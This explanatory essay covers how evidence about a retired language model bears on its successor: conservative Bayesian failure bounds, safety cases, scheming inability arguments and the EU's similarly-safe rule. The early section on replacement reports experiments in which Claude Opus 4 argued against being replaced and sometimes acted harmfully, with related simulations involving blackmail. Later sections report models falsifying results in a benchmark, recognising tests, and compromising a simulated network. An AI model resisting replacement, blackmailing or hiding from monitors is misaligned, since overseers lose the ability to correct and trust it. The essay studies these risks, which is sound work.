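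Anthropic interviewed Claude Opus 3 and also kept it available after retiring it on January 5, 2026. Paying users of its chat service kept access, and developers could request it. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company chose this model partly because many users and researchers valued its character. Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter after the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections. The company has not promised to do the same for other models.

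It is hard to know what the interviews reveal. Anthropic acknowledges that the setting and a model's trust in the company can bias the answers. A model trained on human writing could also produce a convincing farewell without having any feelings about retirement.

### Models that face replacement

The safety concern comes from experiments in which Anthropic told Claude Opus 4, in fictional scenarios, that it would be taken offline and replaced. The model argued for its continued existence, especially when the successor did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no ethical option. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* notes that models in related simulations attempted blackmail and murder.

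These results show that models can misbehave under such pressure, but they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in real use. The scenarios were artificial, and Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognised similar ones as tests. The practical risk also depends on what a model can do. An agent that can read staff email and change servers has much more opportunity to interfere with its replacement than an assistant that only looks up orders.

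Anthropic hopes that milder retirement practices will make such behaviour less likely. Haggstrom rejects this reasoning, arguing that if a company has to shape its policy around the fear of provoking a model, it should not have deployed that model. Besides preserving models, Anthropic wants to train them to respond better to replacement. Even a developer that agrees with Haggstrom might discover the problem only after release, and would then still need a way to reduce the risk.

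Haggstrom accepts that the four downsides together make a considerable case for preservation, but he also objects that a lab might discover after release that a model can help people build biological weapons. If someone could steal the weights, or the model could copy itself elsewhere, deleting them might be safer than keeping Anthropic's promise to preserve them. A commenter on his post suggested moving such weights to a secure offline facility, where researchers could study them for a limited time before deleting them. This would preserve some of their research value but require an exception to a commitment that currently covers every publicly released model.

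## How much does the old model's clean record say about the new one?

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 retires, the support company still has records of three million conversations with it, and staff have to decide how much of that evidence applies to Claude Sonnet 5.5. Engineers face a similar problem when they replace the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They have years of experience with the old system but only a limited number of tests of the new one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how far the old system's record can count as evidence that the new one is reliable.

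Reliability here means a low probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen request of the kind it receives in use. For the support company, one demand is one conversation. The staff must choose which failure to measure, such as promising a refund that the rules forbid. A no-worse-than claim means that the successor's probability of this failure is no higher than the predecessor's. Nobody can be sure of that before the switch, so the assessor holds the claim with a confidence *c*, expressed as a probability.

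### How a small doubt sets the bound

Suppose Sonnet 4.5 promises a forbidden refund in 0.1% of conversations (*p* = 0.001), and the staff are 95% confident that Sonnet 5.5 is no worse (*c* = 0.95). If they are right, the successor's failure probability is at most *p*. If they are wrong, they have made no claim about how bad it is, so it could be as high as 1. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an upper bound on the failure probability that the staff should expect:

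*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × 1 = 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*

With these numbers the bound is about 5.1%, or 51 times the old rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. If the old model had failed only once in a million conversations, the bound would still be 5.0%. A better record for the old model hardly lowers the bound until somebody tests the new one or finds good reasons to reduce the doubt.

The bound allows for the possibility that Sonnet 5.5 promises a forbidden refund in every conversation. Nobody really thinks it might, but nothing the staff have claimed so far rules it out. This is how conservative Bayesian inference works. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with test results. Few people can justify a complete prior, and one chosen for mathematical convenience may be too optimistic without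 anyone noticing. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst answer.

### What direct tests add

Now suppose the staff run *n* tests of Sonnet 5.5 and see no failures. The worst prior can no longer put the 5% doubt on a model that always fails, because such a model would have failed the first test. It has to put the doubt on a failure rate *z* that is bad enough to matter but low enough to survive the tests. The prior then has two points, with probability *c* at *p* and probability 1 − *c* at *z*. A model with failure rate *p* passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so Bayes' rule gives an expected failure probability of

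[*c* × *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*) × *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ] / [*c*(1 − *p*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *z*)ⁿ]

The bound is the highest value that any *z* above *p* can produce. The table applies this formula with *c* = 0.95. Its figures are a new calculation from Littlewood and colleagues' method and do not appear in their work.

| Failure-free tests of the successor | Bound if the old model fails once in 1,000 | Bound if the old model fails once in 1,000,000 |
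|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51,000 per million | 50,000 per million |
| 100 | 1,190 per million | 190 per million |
| 1,000 | 1,020 per million | 20 per million |
| 10,000 | 1,000 per million | 2.9 per million |
| 100,000 | 1,000 per million | 1.2 per million |

For the forbidden refunds, 100 clean tests cut the bound from 5.1% to about 0.12%, and 1,000 cut it to about 0.10%, which is almost the old model's rate. A rarer failure, such as revealing another customer's address, needs far more testing. If the old model did this once in a million conversations, 1,000 clean tests would still leave a bound of 20 in a million. At 10,000 conversations a day, a rate of 20 in a million would mean one failure every five days, compared with one every hundred days for the old model.

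The pattern arises because the bound is close to *p* + 0.019/*n* when *c* = 0.95 and *n*, the number of clean tests, is more than a few dozen. The first term comes from the old model's record. The second comes from doubt about the successor, and only direct tests can shrink it. The two terms are equal at about 19 tests when *p* is one in a thousand, and at about 19,000 when *p* is one in a million.

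The old record is still strong evidence if the 95% is justified. An assessor who knew nothing about either model and thought every failure rate equally likely would expect about 1,000 failures per million after 1,000 clean tests. The old record and the claim that the new model is no worse than the old one together reduce that to 20 per million.

The staff do not know *p* exactly, however. By the rule of three, three million clean conversations give them 95% confidence that *p* is at most one in a million. Littlewood and colleagues account for this uncertainty by subtracting the doubt about the old model from the confidence in the new one. If the staff are 95% sure of each, *c* effectively drops to 0.90, and the bound after 1,000 clean tests doubles from 20 to 40 per million.

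### Why rare failures outlast testing

Tests reveal frequent failures quickly. A model that fails in 5% of conversations has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tests (0.95¹⁰⁰). But a model that fails once in 100,000 conversations has a 99% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so passing them is weak evidence that a model doesn't have such a rare fault.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to learn about rare failures from fewer tests. The researchers adjust a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often. They sample answers from this version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it. This requires access to the model's internals, so a customer of a hosted model would have to rely on the provider to do it.

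Another approach is to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, and used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk across up to 1,000 times as many queries. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) found that such forecasts, when tested on toxic prompts from real users, underestimated the chance of an answer beginning with an offensive word for all eleven language models.

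A company can also limit how much it needs to know at the start. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new aircraft type, which might complete 1,000 test flights before certification and then fly hundreds of millions of times. At first, the regulator needs only enough confidence to cover six months of flights by a small fleet. Safe operation in that period then supports flying a larger fleet in the next.

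The same reasoning works for the support company. After 1,000 clean tests, a bound of 20 per million means at most 0.2 expected failures in the first 10,000 real conversations. If the staff check those conversations and find no failures, the bound falls to about 2.7 per million, which means at most 0.27 expected failures in the next 100,000. This works only if someone looks for leaked addresses, because unchecked conversations can't be counted as clean tests.

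### Why the old failure rate is an optimistic starting point

Littlewood and colleagues show that it can be too optimistic to assume that the new model is like the old one and then update that belief with tests, even if the new model is certain to be better.

Suppose nobody counted how often Sonnet 4.5 made a particular mistake. The staff think it happened in either 10% or 0.01% of conversations, with equal probability. They are certain that Sonnet 5.5 is no worse, and Sonnet 5.5 passes 100 tests. If they use their belief about the old model as the prior for the new one, the tests almost eliminate the 10% possibility, and the expected failure rate falls to 0.0103%.

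But a model that is no worse than one that fails 10% of the time could still fail 1% of the time. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, so the tests are less likely to catch it than a model with a 10% failure rate. If Sonnet 5.5 fails 1% of the time in the case where Sonnet 4.5 failed 10% of the time, and matches it in the other case, the expected failure rate after the tests is 0.28%. That is 27 times the first answer, even though Sonnet 5.5 is no worse than Sonnet 4.5 in either case.

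The effect grows with the number of tests. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor expects the old system to have a failure rate of 0.1% and is certain that the new system is no worse. After 100,000 clean tests, the worst-case expected failure rate is 26 per million. Using the assessor's beliefs about the old system as an ordinary prior for the new one would give about 9 per million.

### When a longer clean record stops helping

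The bound in the table never falls below the old failure rate, however many tests the successor passes, because a successor that is certainly no worse may still be only equally good. This limit doesn't apply if the old system might be perfect, meaning that it can never fail in the relevant way. Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who gives perfection a 50% chance, is 99% sure that the old failure rate is below 0.1%, and is 90% confident that the new system is no worse. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0037%. Without the chance of perfection, it stays at 0.1%.

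Some reactor protection software is simple enough for engineers to argue that it may contain no faults. That argument would be hard to defend for a language model, which can produce almost any text. A company can make one kind of failure practically impossible, for example by giving the assistant no way to issue refunds. But that protection comes from the surrounding software, so it covers both the old and new models as long as the software stays the same.

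A long record for the old system can even reduce confidence in the new one. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) extended the method from expected failure rates to confidence that a failure rate is below a target. In one example, a company moves a self-driving car to a new city, and the target is at most one fatal event per 100 million miles. For each city, the company is 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than the target. It is also 95% confident that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one.

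Before the car has driven in the new city, a clean record in the old one can raise worst-case confidence that it meets the target in the new city from about 89% to 94%. This confidence peaks at 460 million clean miles, then falls to 86% at ten billion miles, according to the paper's formula. A record that long makes it likely that the car is exceptionally safe in the old city, and the company's stated beliefs allow for the possibility that a car that safe there always narrowly misses the target in the new one.

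Salako and colleagues expect readers to find that worst case unreasonable, but they advise against dismissing it just because its conclusion is unwelcome. It may reveal that the assessor left out evidence or made a mistake in turning the evidence into numbers.

The staff may be 95% confident that a typical new model from Anthropic is no worse than a typical old one. But if Sonnet 4.5 turns out to have been unusually reliable at handling refunds, they should be less confident that a successor will match it.

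### A car that changes seasons

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, used the method to work out how much weight to give old evidence. In their example, a self-driving car has operated without failure in a city during autumn and winter, and an assessor wants to know how much this record counts as evidence that the car will be safe in spring and summer. The car itself does not change, and the paper leaves changes to the system, such as software updates, to future work.

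The target is at most one failure per 1,000 driving scenarios. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the true failure rate is no more than one in 10,000. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios but only 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the paper reports 84.4% confidence that the car meets the target. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 90%, which makes them worth about 120 summer scenarios as evidence.

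These inputs are invented, not taken from driving data. The confidence figures also seem slightly too high for a worst case. For example, an assessor could meet the stated conditions by putting an 80% chance on a summer failure rate of one in 10,000 and a 20% chance on a rate just above one in 1,000. After 200 clean summer scenarios, that assessor would be 82.7% confident, below the reported 84.4%.

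The ratio of roughly eight to one is therefore an illustration and does not carry over to the support company, because replacing Sonnet 4.5 changes all the weights, while a change of season leaves the car's software the same. We also have no measurements of the two models that correspond to the 14% and 9%.

### From reactors to language models

The theory assumes that each request is an independent draw from a stable mix of uses and that the check for failure is accurate. Zhao, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) that the basic concepts still apply to language models but that nearly every part of the calculation becomes harder.

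The mix of uses tends to change when the model does, and a new mix can raise even an unchanged model's error rate, as it did for the shop that got more refund questions after the holidays. The effect can be large. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Companies often adopt a more capable successor to give it harder work, so the old record may describe tasks that make up a shrinking share of the new model's use.

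Engineers have made this mistake with unchanged software. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a guidance component that had worked on Ariane 4. Engineers wrongly believed the new rocket would be no more demanding for the component. If the support company changes both the model and its tasks, it needs one claim that the new model is no worse than the old one and another that the new tasks are no harder. With 5% doubt about each claim, its confidence that both are true could be as low as 90%.

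Failures also tend to come in groups, because a model that misunderstands one refund rule will probably get most questions about that rule wrong. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider the most extreme case, where the first test decides the result of all the others. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 uses would then have almost a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. They find that if an assessor sees even a 5% chance that failures cluster, worst-case confidence rises at first as clean tests accumulate but eventually falls towards zero.

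*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests models in 40 workplace scenarios where breaking a rule would help them meet a target. In one, an agent could fill its quota for a clinical trial by falsifying patients' laboratory results. Each scenario came in two wordings, which made 80 runs per model. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations. Because the two wordings of a scenario are closely related, the researchers calculated the upper bound on its rate of serious violations from 40 scenarios instead of 80 runs, which gave 8.8%. Counting the runs as independent would have roughly halved that bound.

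The theory also assumes that someone notices every failure. Missed failures make the old model's record look better than it is, and if the successor's failures are harder to spot, the comparison will favor the successor. Zhao cites a 2024 study of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, in which models trained to follow instructions were correct more often but avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Human participants missed some of the errors. A company that counted complaints could therefore conclude that such a successor was no worse than the old model when its errors were only harder to notice.

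Evaluation awareness causes a similar problem. If the successor recognises the tests and is more careful during them, clean results reduce the calculated 0.019/*n* term but not the actual risk.

A single failure probability may not make sense for deliberate attacks. Zhao notes that attackers choose their requests in response to a system's defences. A trick that works on Sonnet 5.5 could never appear in a million ordinary conversations, then appear in thousands once someone publishes it. Whatever its record with ordinary customers, a company needs separate evidence about attacks, such as red-teaming results.

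### Where a value for *c* could come from

The result depends heavily on *c*, but Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had given it a numerical value in practice. The table shows the bound after 1,000 clean tests when the old model fails once in a million conversations.

| Confidence that the successor is no worse | Bound on the expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 280 per million |
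| 90% | 40 per million |
| 95% | 20 per million |
| 99% | 4.7 per million |

An assessor with 50% confidence would need about 15,000 clean tests to reach the bound that one with 95% confidence reaches after 1,000.

Salako and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that a new version is at least as good as the old one from how often similar changes have made things worse. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value for bug fixes, since programmers who fix a bug are more likely to improve a program than to harm it. How often a new language model is worse than the old one depends heavily on the type of failure. Accuracy rose in 29 of 30 comparisons in Sheng and Lu's tests of open models, but scores fell in 19 of 40 in Fan and colleagues' tests of truthfulness, bias and refusals.

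Li and colleagues also compared nine models with their predecessors on their workplace scenarios. The rate of serious violations fell in five pairs and rose in four, which would suggest a *c* of about 56%. With only nine pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 86%. Most of the changes were small enough to be noise, but not the increases from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

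Other studies give a mixed picture:

- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that newer models generally broke fewer rules, across 72 models. The improvement was consistent for Claude and GPT models but less so for Gemini and Qwen.
- *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often against newer GPT and Claude models, and less often against newer Pixtral and Qwen models.
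- *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that safety got worse in Gemma 3, while attacks succeeded least often against Gemma 4.

GPT models improved in the first of these studies and got worse in the second, and Li and colleagues also saw a decline. A single value of *c* for "safety" therefore means little, and the support company needs separate values for forbidden refunds and leaked addresses. Because these studies used difficult scenarios or deliberate attacks, they are only a rough guide to how often a successor does worse with ordinary customers.

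The reason for expecting an improvement matters as much as the old model's record. Salako and colleagues distinguish several kinds of evidence. A new system built by better methods will probably be better, but any one such system may be an exception. Adding an independent safety check to an unchanged system gives much stronger support, because the new version should fail only where the old one would also fail. Replacing a language model with its successor provides the first kind of evidence. If the support company instead kept Sonnet 4.5 and added a program that blocked any refund promise outside the rules, it would have the second kind, which could justify a *c* close to 1 for that failure.

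A provider's own comparison may not supply the missing number either. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) shows that two well-supported findings do not always combine into a third. The support company might know that Sonnet 4.5 rarely leaked addresses, and Anthropic might show that Sonnet 5.5 is safer on Anthropic's tests. Together, these findings don't establish that Sonnet 5.5 will rarely leak addresses at this company, because Anthropic's tests involved different requests and failures. Combining the findings would require showing that they concern the same thing.

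The company's own comparison is more relevant, but it mostly concerns common failures. If both models answer the same 1,000 refund questions and the successor makes clearly fewer mistakes, the staff have good grounds for a high *c* on refund mistakes. But if neither model leaks an address in those conversations, the comparison gives almost no evidence of which leaks more often. The staff therefore have to base *c* for rare failures on indirect evidence, and the bound depends most on *c* for those same failures.

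A precise number may hide how weak this evidence is. *Safe AI* (2022) warns that methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments can give implausible results, and argues that relying on them is unjustified without strong evidence that the numbers are trustworthy. The staff can reduce this risk by repeating the calculation with several values of *c*. If the switch looks acceptable at 50%, they don't need to settle on an exact value. If it looks acceptable only at 99%, the decision requires more confidence than the history of model updates supports.

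## Which parts of a safety argument survive a change of model?

A support company has several reasons to trust its AI assistant, and only some of them depend on the model. The assistant can't pay out refunds because it isn't connected to the payment system. In tests, it rarely promised a refund that the rules forbid. A filter blocks any reply that contains another customer's address, and staff read a sample of conversations every week. Nobody has reported a leaked address in three million conversations. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaces Sonnet 4.5, the assistant still can't pay out refunds, but the test results apply only to the old model.

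Engineers call a structured set of such reasons a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the assistant will not reveal another customer's address". The evidence might be a log of 1,000 tests in which the filter caught every address. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the filter checks every reply and the test addresses looked like real ones.

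A change of model can break the argument even though the evidence is still accurate. If Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the replies in those 1,000 tests, someone now has to explain why the filter should work equally well on replies from Sonnet 5.5.

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers build a system to a specification and the argument for its safety usually holds until the design changes. AI developers, however, discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Lee and colleagues point out that a company that builds on another firm's model may also be unable to freeze the configuration it assessed.

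| Kind of evidence | What must stay the same for the old result to hold | What to retest with a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model failed at a dangerous task | The model, its tools, and the skill and budget of anyone trying to misuse it | Everything, unless the successor is clearly less capable |
| Conduct: the model behaved well in tests | The weights, instructions, tools and reasoning setting | Everything, using the old questions and some new ones |
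| Outside safeguards: filters, monitors and limits built into software | The safeguard, and the kind of text or action it has to catch | Filters and monitors on the successor's own output; for built-in limits, whether they still apply |
| Security and staff procedures | The attackers' abilities, the value of what they could steal, and the staff's workload | Defences against stronger attackers, and whether staff notice the successor's mistakes |
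| Incident history | The causes of past incidents | Each past incident, replayed with the successor |

### How an inability argument expires

An inability argument claims that a model is safe because it could not do the harmful thing even if it tried. Its advantage is that nobody has to know how the model would choose to behave. Its two premises are that the harm requires a certain ability and that the model lacks it. Testers support the second premise by giving the model the task repeatedly, with good tools and with its safeguards off, because a refusal would hide what it can do.

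Evidence of ability usually carries over to a more capable successor, but evidence of inability does not. If the old model could break into a company's network, the new one probably can too. The old model's failure to do so is only weak evidence that the successor would fail, because the developer trained the successor to do more.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows that such evidence can stop applying entirely when the model changes. The institute ran three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s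 GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

The models worked without human help and with their cyber safeguards disabled. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose design had passed a security review and in which the institute had not planted a way in. But no security team was watching the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without its safeguards, so disabling them does not explain the difference between the models.

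Chance does not explain the difference either. With 95% confidence, a model that succeeds 11 times out of 11 has a true success rate of at least 76% (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05), and a model that fails 12 times out of 12 has a true success rate of at most 22% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

The 22% also shows that a dozen failures are weak evidence of inability. An attacker whose model succeeded 22% of the time would have about a 92% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.78¹⁰). Repeated attempts need not be expensive, since Thesis9 estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost $50 in computing.

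An inability claim also has to specify the task. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, examined GPT-6 Astra before the institute published its results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could find and exploit serious weaknesses, but that the abilities observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra did compromise the institute's hardened network. These findings are compatible because the targets differed and the institute's network had no active defenders. But shortening Irregular's conclusion to "Astra cannot break into a secured network" would have made it false, even for the same model.

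OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber abilities as High, the level below Critical in its safety framework. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, so the company could no longer base its argument that the release was safe on what the model was unable to do. It had to rely on refusals, monitoring and other safeguards, which need their own evidence.

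### The review of DeepMind's inability argument

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit inability argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming when people used it inside the company. To cause such harm, a model would need to be as good as the most skilled humans at evading oversight. It would also need situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

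*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outsiders that took about four person-months. The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing the safety case but find serious gaps in it. They dispute its premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. In both cases, a change to an important system got past the ordinary controls without any stealth.

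These were accidents, and a model that planned such damage might still have to hide its intentions. But they undermine the assumption that ordinary oversight stops anyone who is not exceptionally stealthy. That assumption is about the workplace, so no test of Gemini or its successor could settle it. A deployer has to examine such assumptions separately from the test scores.

The reviewers also found that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to its claim that the model was not reliably stealthy on the particular tasks used. They found only weak support for the broader claim that the model lacked the stealth to cause harm in real use.

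The argument can also fail over time, because developers deliberately improve some of the abilities it assumes the model lacks. A model that understands its situation is more useful, so DeepMind has commercial reasons to build that ability, even though the safety argument relies on its absence. Barrett and colleagues also point out that frontier models change continually between major releases. They write that evidence about one version gives "no guarantee" about even a slightly modified one unless the developer controls changes and repeats its tests.

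They therefore call on developers to state how long a safety case should hold and what would end it. Model updates, jumps in capability and wider deployment should trigger a new evaluation. The case should also have measurable limits tied to the model version, where people use it, and capability thresholds. A developer could, for instance, declare a case valid for one snapshot, for named teams whose model cannot change live systems, and only while the model's score on stealth tests stays below a stated level. When one of those conditions fails, staff know they can no longer rely on the case, even if nothing has gone wrong.

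The reviewers add a risk that testing only the successor would miss. The current model might weaken a company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and the successor could then exploit the weakness. If the current model helped write the monitoring software, the company should check that software before trusting it to monitor the successor.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on a deployment or had published it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind meant it to meet. But their point about expiry holds either way, because a reader could easily apply the conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro to the next Gemini.

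### Tests of conduct

Tests of conduct measure what a model chooses to do, such as whether it refuses a harmful request or follows the refund rules. The scores apply only to the model tested, because new weights can change any behaviour, but the questions, marking rules and old scores are still useful as a baseline. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reused jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing to check that they did not work on the new model. OpenAI also requires a new model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use it internally.

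Withstanding old attacks shows that a successor resists known tricks. It is weaker evidence that the successor will resist tricks invented for it, so a lab also needs to test it against new attacks.

Better conduct does not necessarily make up for the loss of an inability argument. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol let through nearly five times as many. But if the requests had all been for attacks like the one on Zero Energy, Sol would have failed at those it accepted and Astra would nearly always have succeeded, so Astra could have done more harm despite refusing more often.

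The real comparison is more complicated, because the test requests were not attacks on that network, and OpenAI monitors use and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. The example shows only that a lab cannot judge a change in refusals without knowing what the model can do when it does not refuse.

### Safeguards around the model

A limit built into the surrounding software, such as the assistant having no connection to the payment system, transfers best. The staff have to check that nobody added the connection during the switch, and they should also look for indirect routes to the same result. For example, if the successor can now email the accounts department, it might persuade someone there to make the payment.

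Filters transfer less well because they have to recognise what the model produces. Suppose the support company's filter catches 95% of leaked addresses when Sonnet 4.5 writes them in its usual format. Suppose also that Sonnet 5.5 writes a fifth of its leaked addresses in a new way, perhaps spread over two sentences, and the filter catches only half of those. The same filter would then catch 86% overall (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%), so the share that gets through would rise from 5% to 14%.

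To find this out, the staff have to run the filter on the successor's own replies. Testing it on old saved replies would still give 95%. Because real leaks are rare, the staff could instruct Sonnet 5.5 to include invented addresses in test replies and count how many the filter misses. They should also check how often the filter blocks harmless replies, because staff may loosen or switch off a filter that interrupts too many ordinary conversations.

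### Security, staff and past incidents

Evidence about security depends little on the model's weights. If an audit shows that only five people can open the customer database, that remains true after a change of model. But five may no longer be few enough, or the company's other defences may no longer be strong enough. A lab's new model may also be more valuable to thieves than its predecessor, so its weights may need stronger protection.

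Security evidence can also become outdated when other people gain access to a stronger model. In the Zero Energy test, specialists had reviewed the network's design, yet two AI models found a way through it. A real company with a favourable security review from early 2026 may now face more capable attackers, even if its own model and network haven't changed. After the result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called on organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

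Procedures that rely on people need another kind of retest. The support company's staff may still read conversations every Monday, but they have learned to recognise Sonnet 4.5's mistakes, and Sonnet 5.5's may be different. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI systems can produce more output than people can realistically review and that reviewers tend to trust them more over time. In DeepMind's own tests, models influenced human decisions undetected in 35% to 56% of cases. The company could add deliberately wrong replies in Sonnet 5.5's style to the Monday sample and count how many the staff notice.

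A past incident remains useful as a warning and a test case after the model changes. If an outdated policy page caused Sonnet 4.5 to give a wrong refund period, Sonnet 5.5 may repeat the mistake when it reads the same page. The staff should replay the incident and check that someone has corrected the page. An absence of incidents carries over much less well, because the Bayesian bound depends on how confident the staff are that the successor is no worse.

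### Argument by analogy with an earlier model

A developer can also argue that a new model is probably safe because it is similar, in the ways that matter, to an earlier model that turned out to be acceptably safe. Lee and colleagues note that evaluators often reason by comparison because AI tasks may have no agreed standard of correctness. Arguing from similarity saves a great deal of work, and it is reasonable when the change is small and people understand why the earlier model was safe.

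The weak point of comparing two models is deciding which similarities matter. Irregular's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show how such a comparison can mislead. Sol scored 51% and Astra 52% on short tests of evading detection, and Sol scored 94% and Astra 100% on short simulations of network attacks. Despite these similar scores, one model failed every time on Zero Energy, while the other succeeded in every run it completed.

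One possible reason is that small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If a task has 40 steps and fails when any step fails, a model that completes each step 94% of the time finishes about 8% of such tasks (0.94⁴⁰), while one at 99.5% finishes about 82%. This is only an illustration, since real models can often retry a failed step, but it shows why short tests on which both models score well are poor evidence that they are equally safe on longer work.

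Small increases in a dangerous ability can also accumulate unnoticed if a lab fully tests one model, then compares each new model only with the one before. Ten successive increases of 5% would each look harmless, but they compound to 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Comparing every new model with the last fully tested one avoids this.

The earlier model may also have been safe for a reason that no longer applies, such as who had access to it. A lab that offered a model to 50 carefully chosen customers has a record of how those customers used it. If the lab then releases a similar model to everyone, that record doesn't show how the wider group of users will behave.

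### The EU's rule on similarly safe models

The European Union has made this kind of comparison a formal rule. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models and "systemic risks", or very large-scale dangers. Developers must always consider four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

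The code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following it complies with the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had expressed support for it and that Meta had refused to sign it.

Under the code, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. It does this separately for each systemic risk, so a successor might qualify for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

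- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. Otherwise, it must have completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report.
- The developer has enough information about its design, capabilities, tendencies, uses and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs everything a full assessment would require, including the weights.
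- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk from it is unacceptable.

The new model then has to pass three comparisons with the reference model:

- After identifying the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
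- There are no known differences in its design, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

The developer has to allow a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable one or to complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped.

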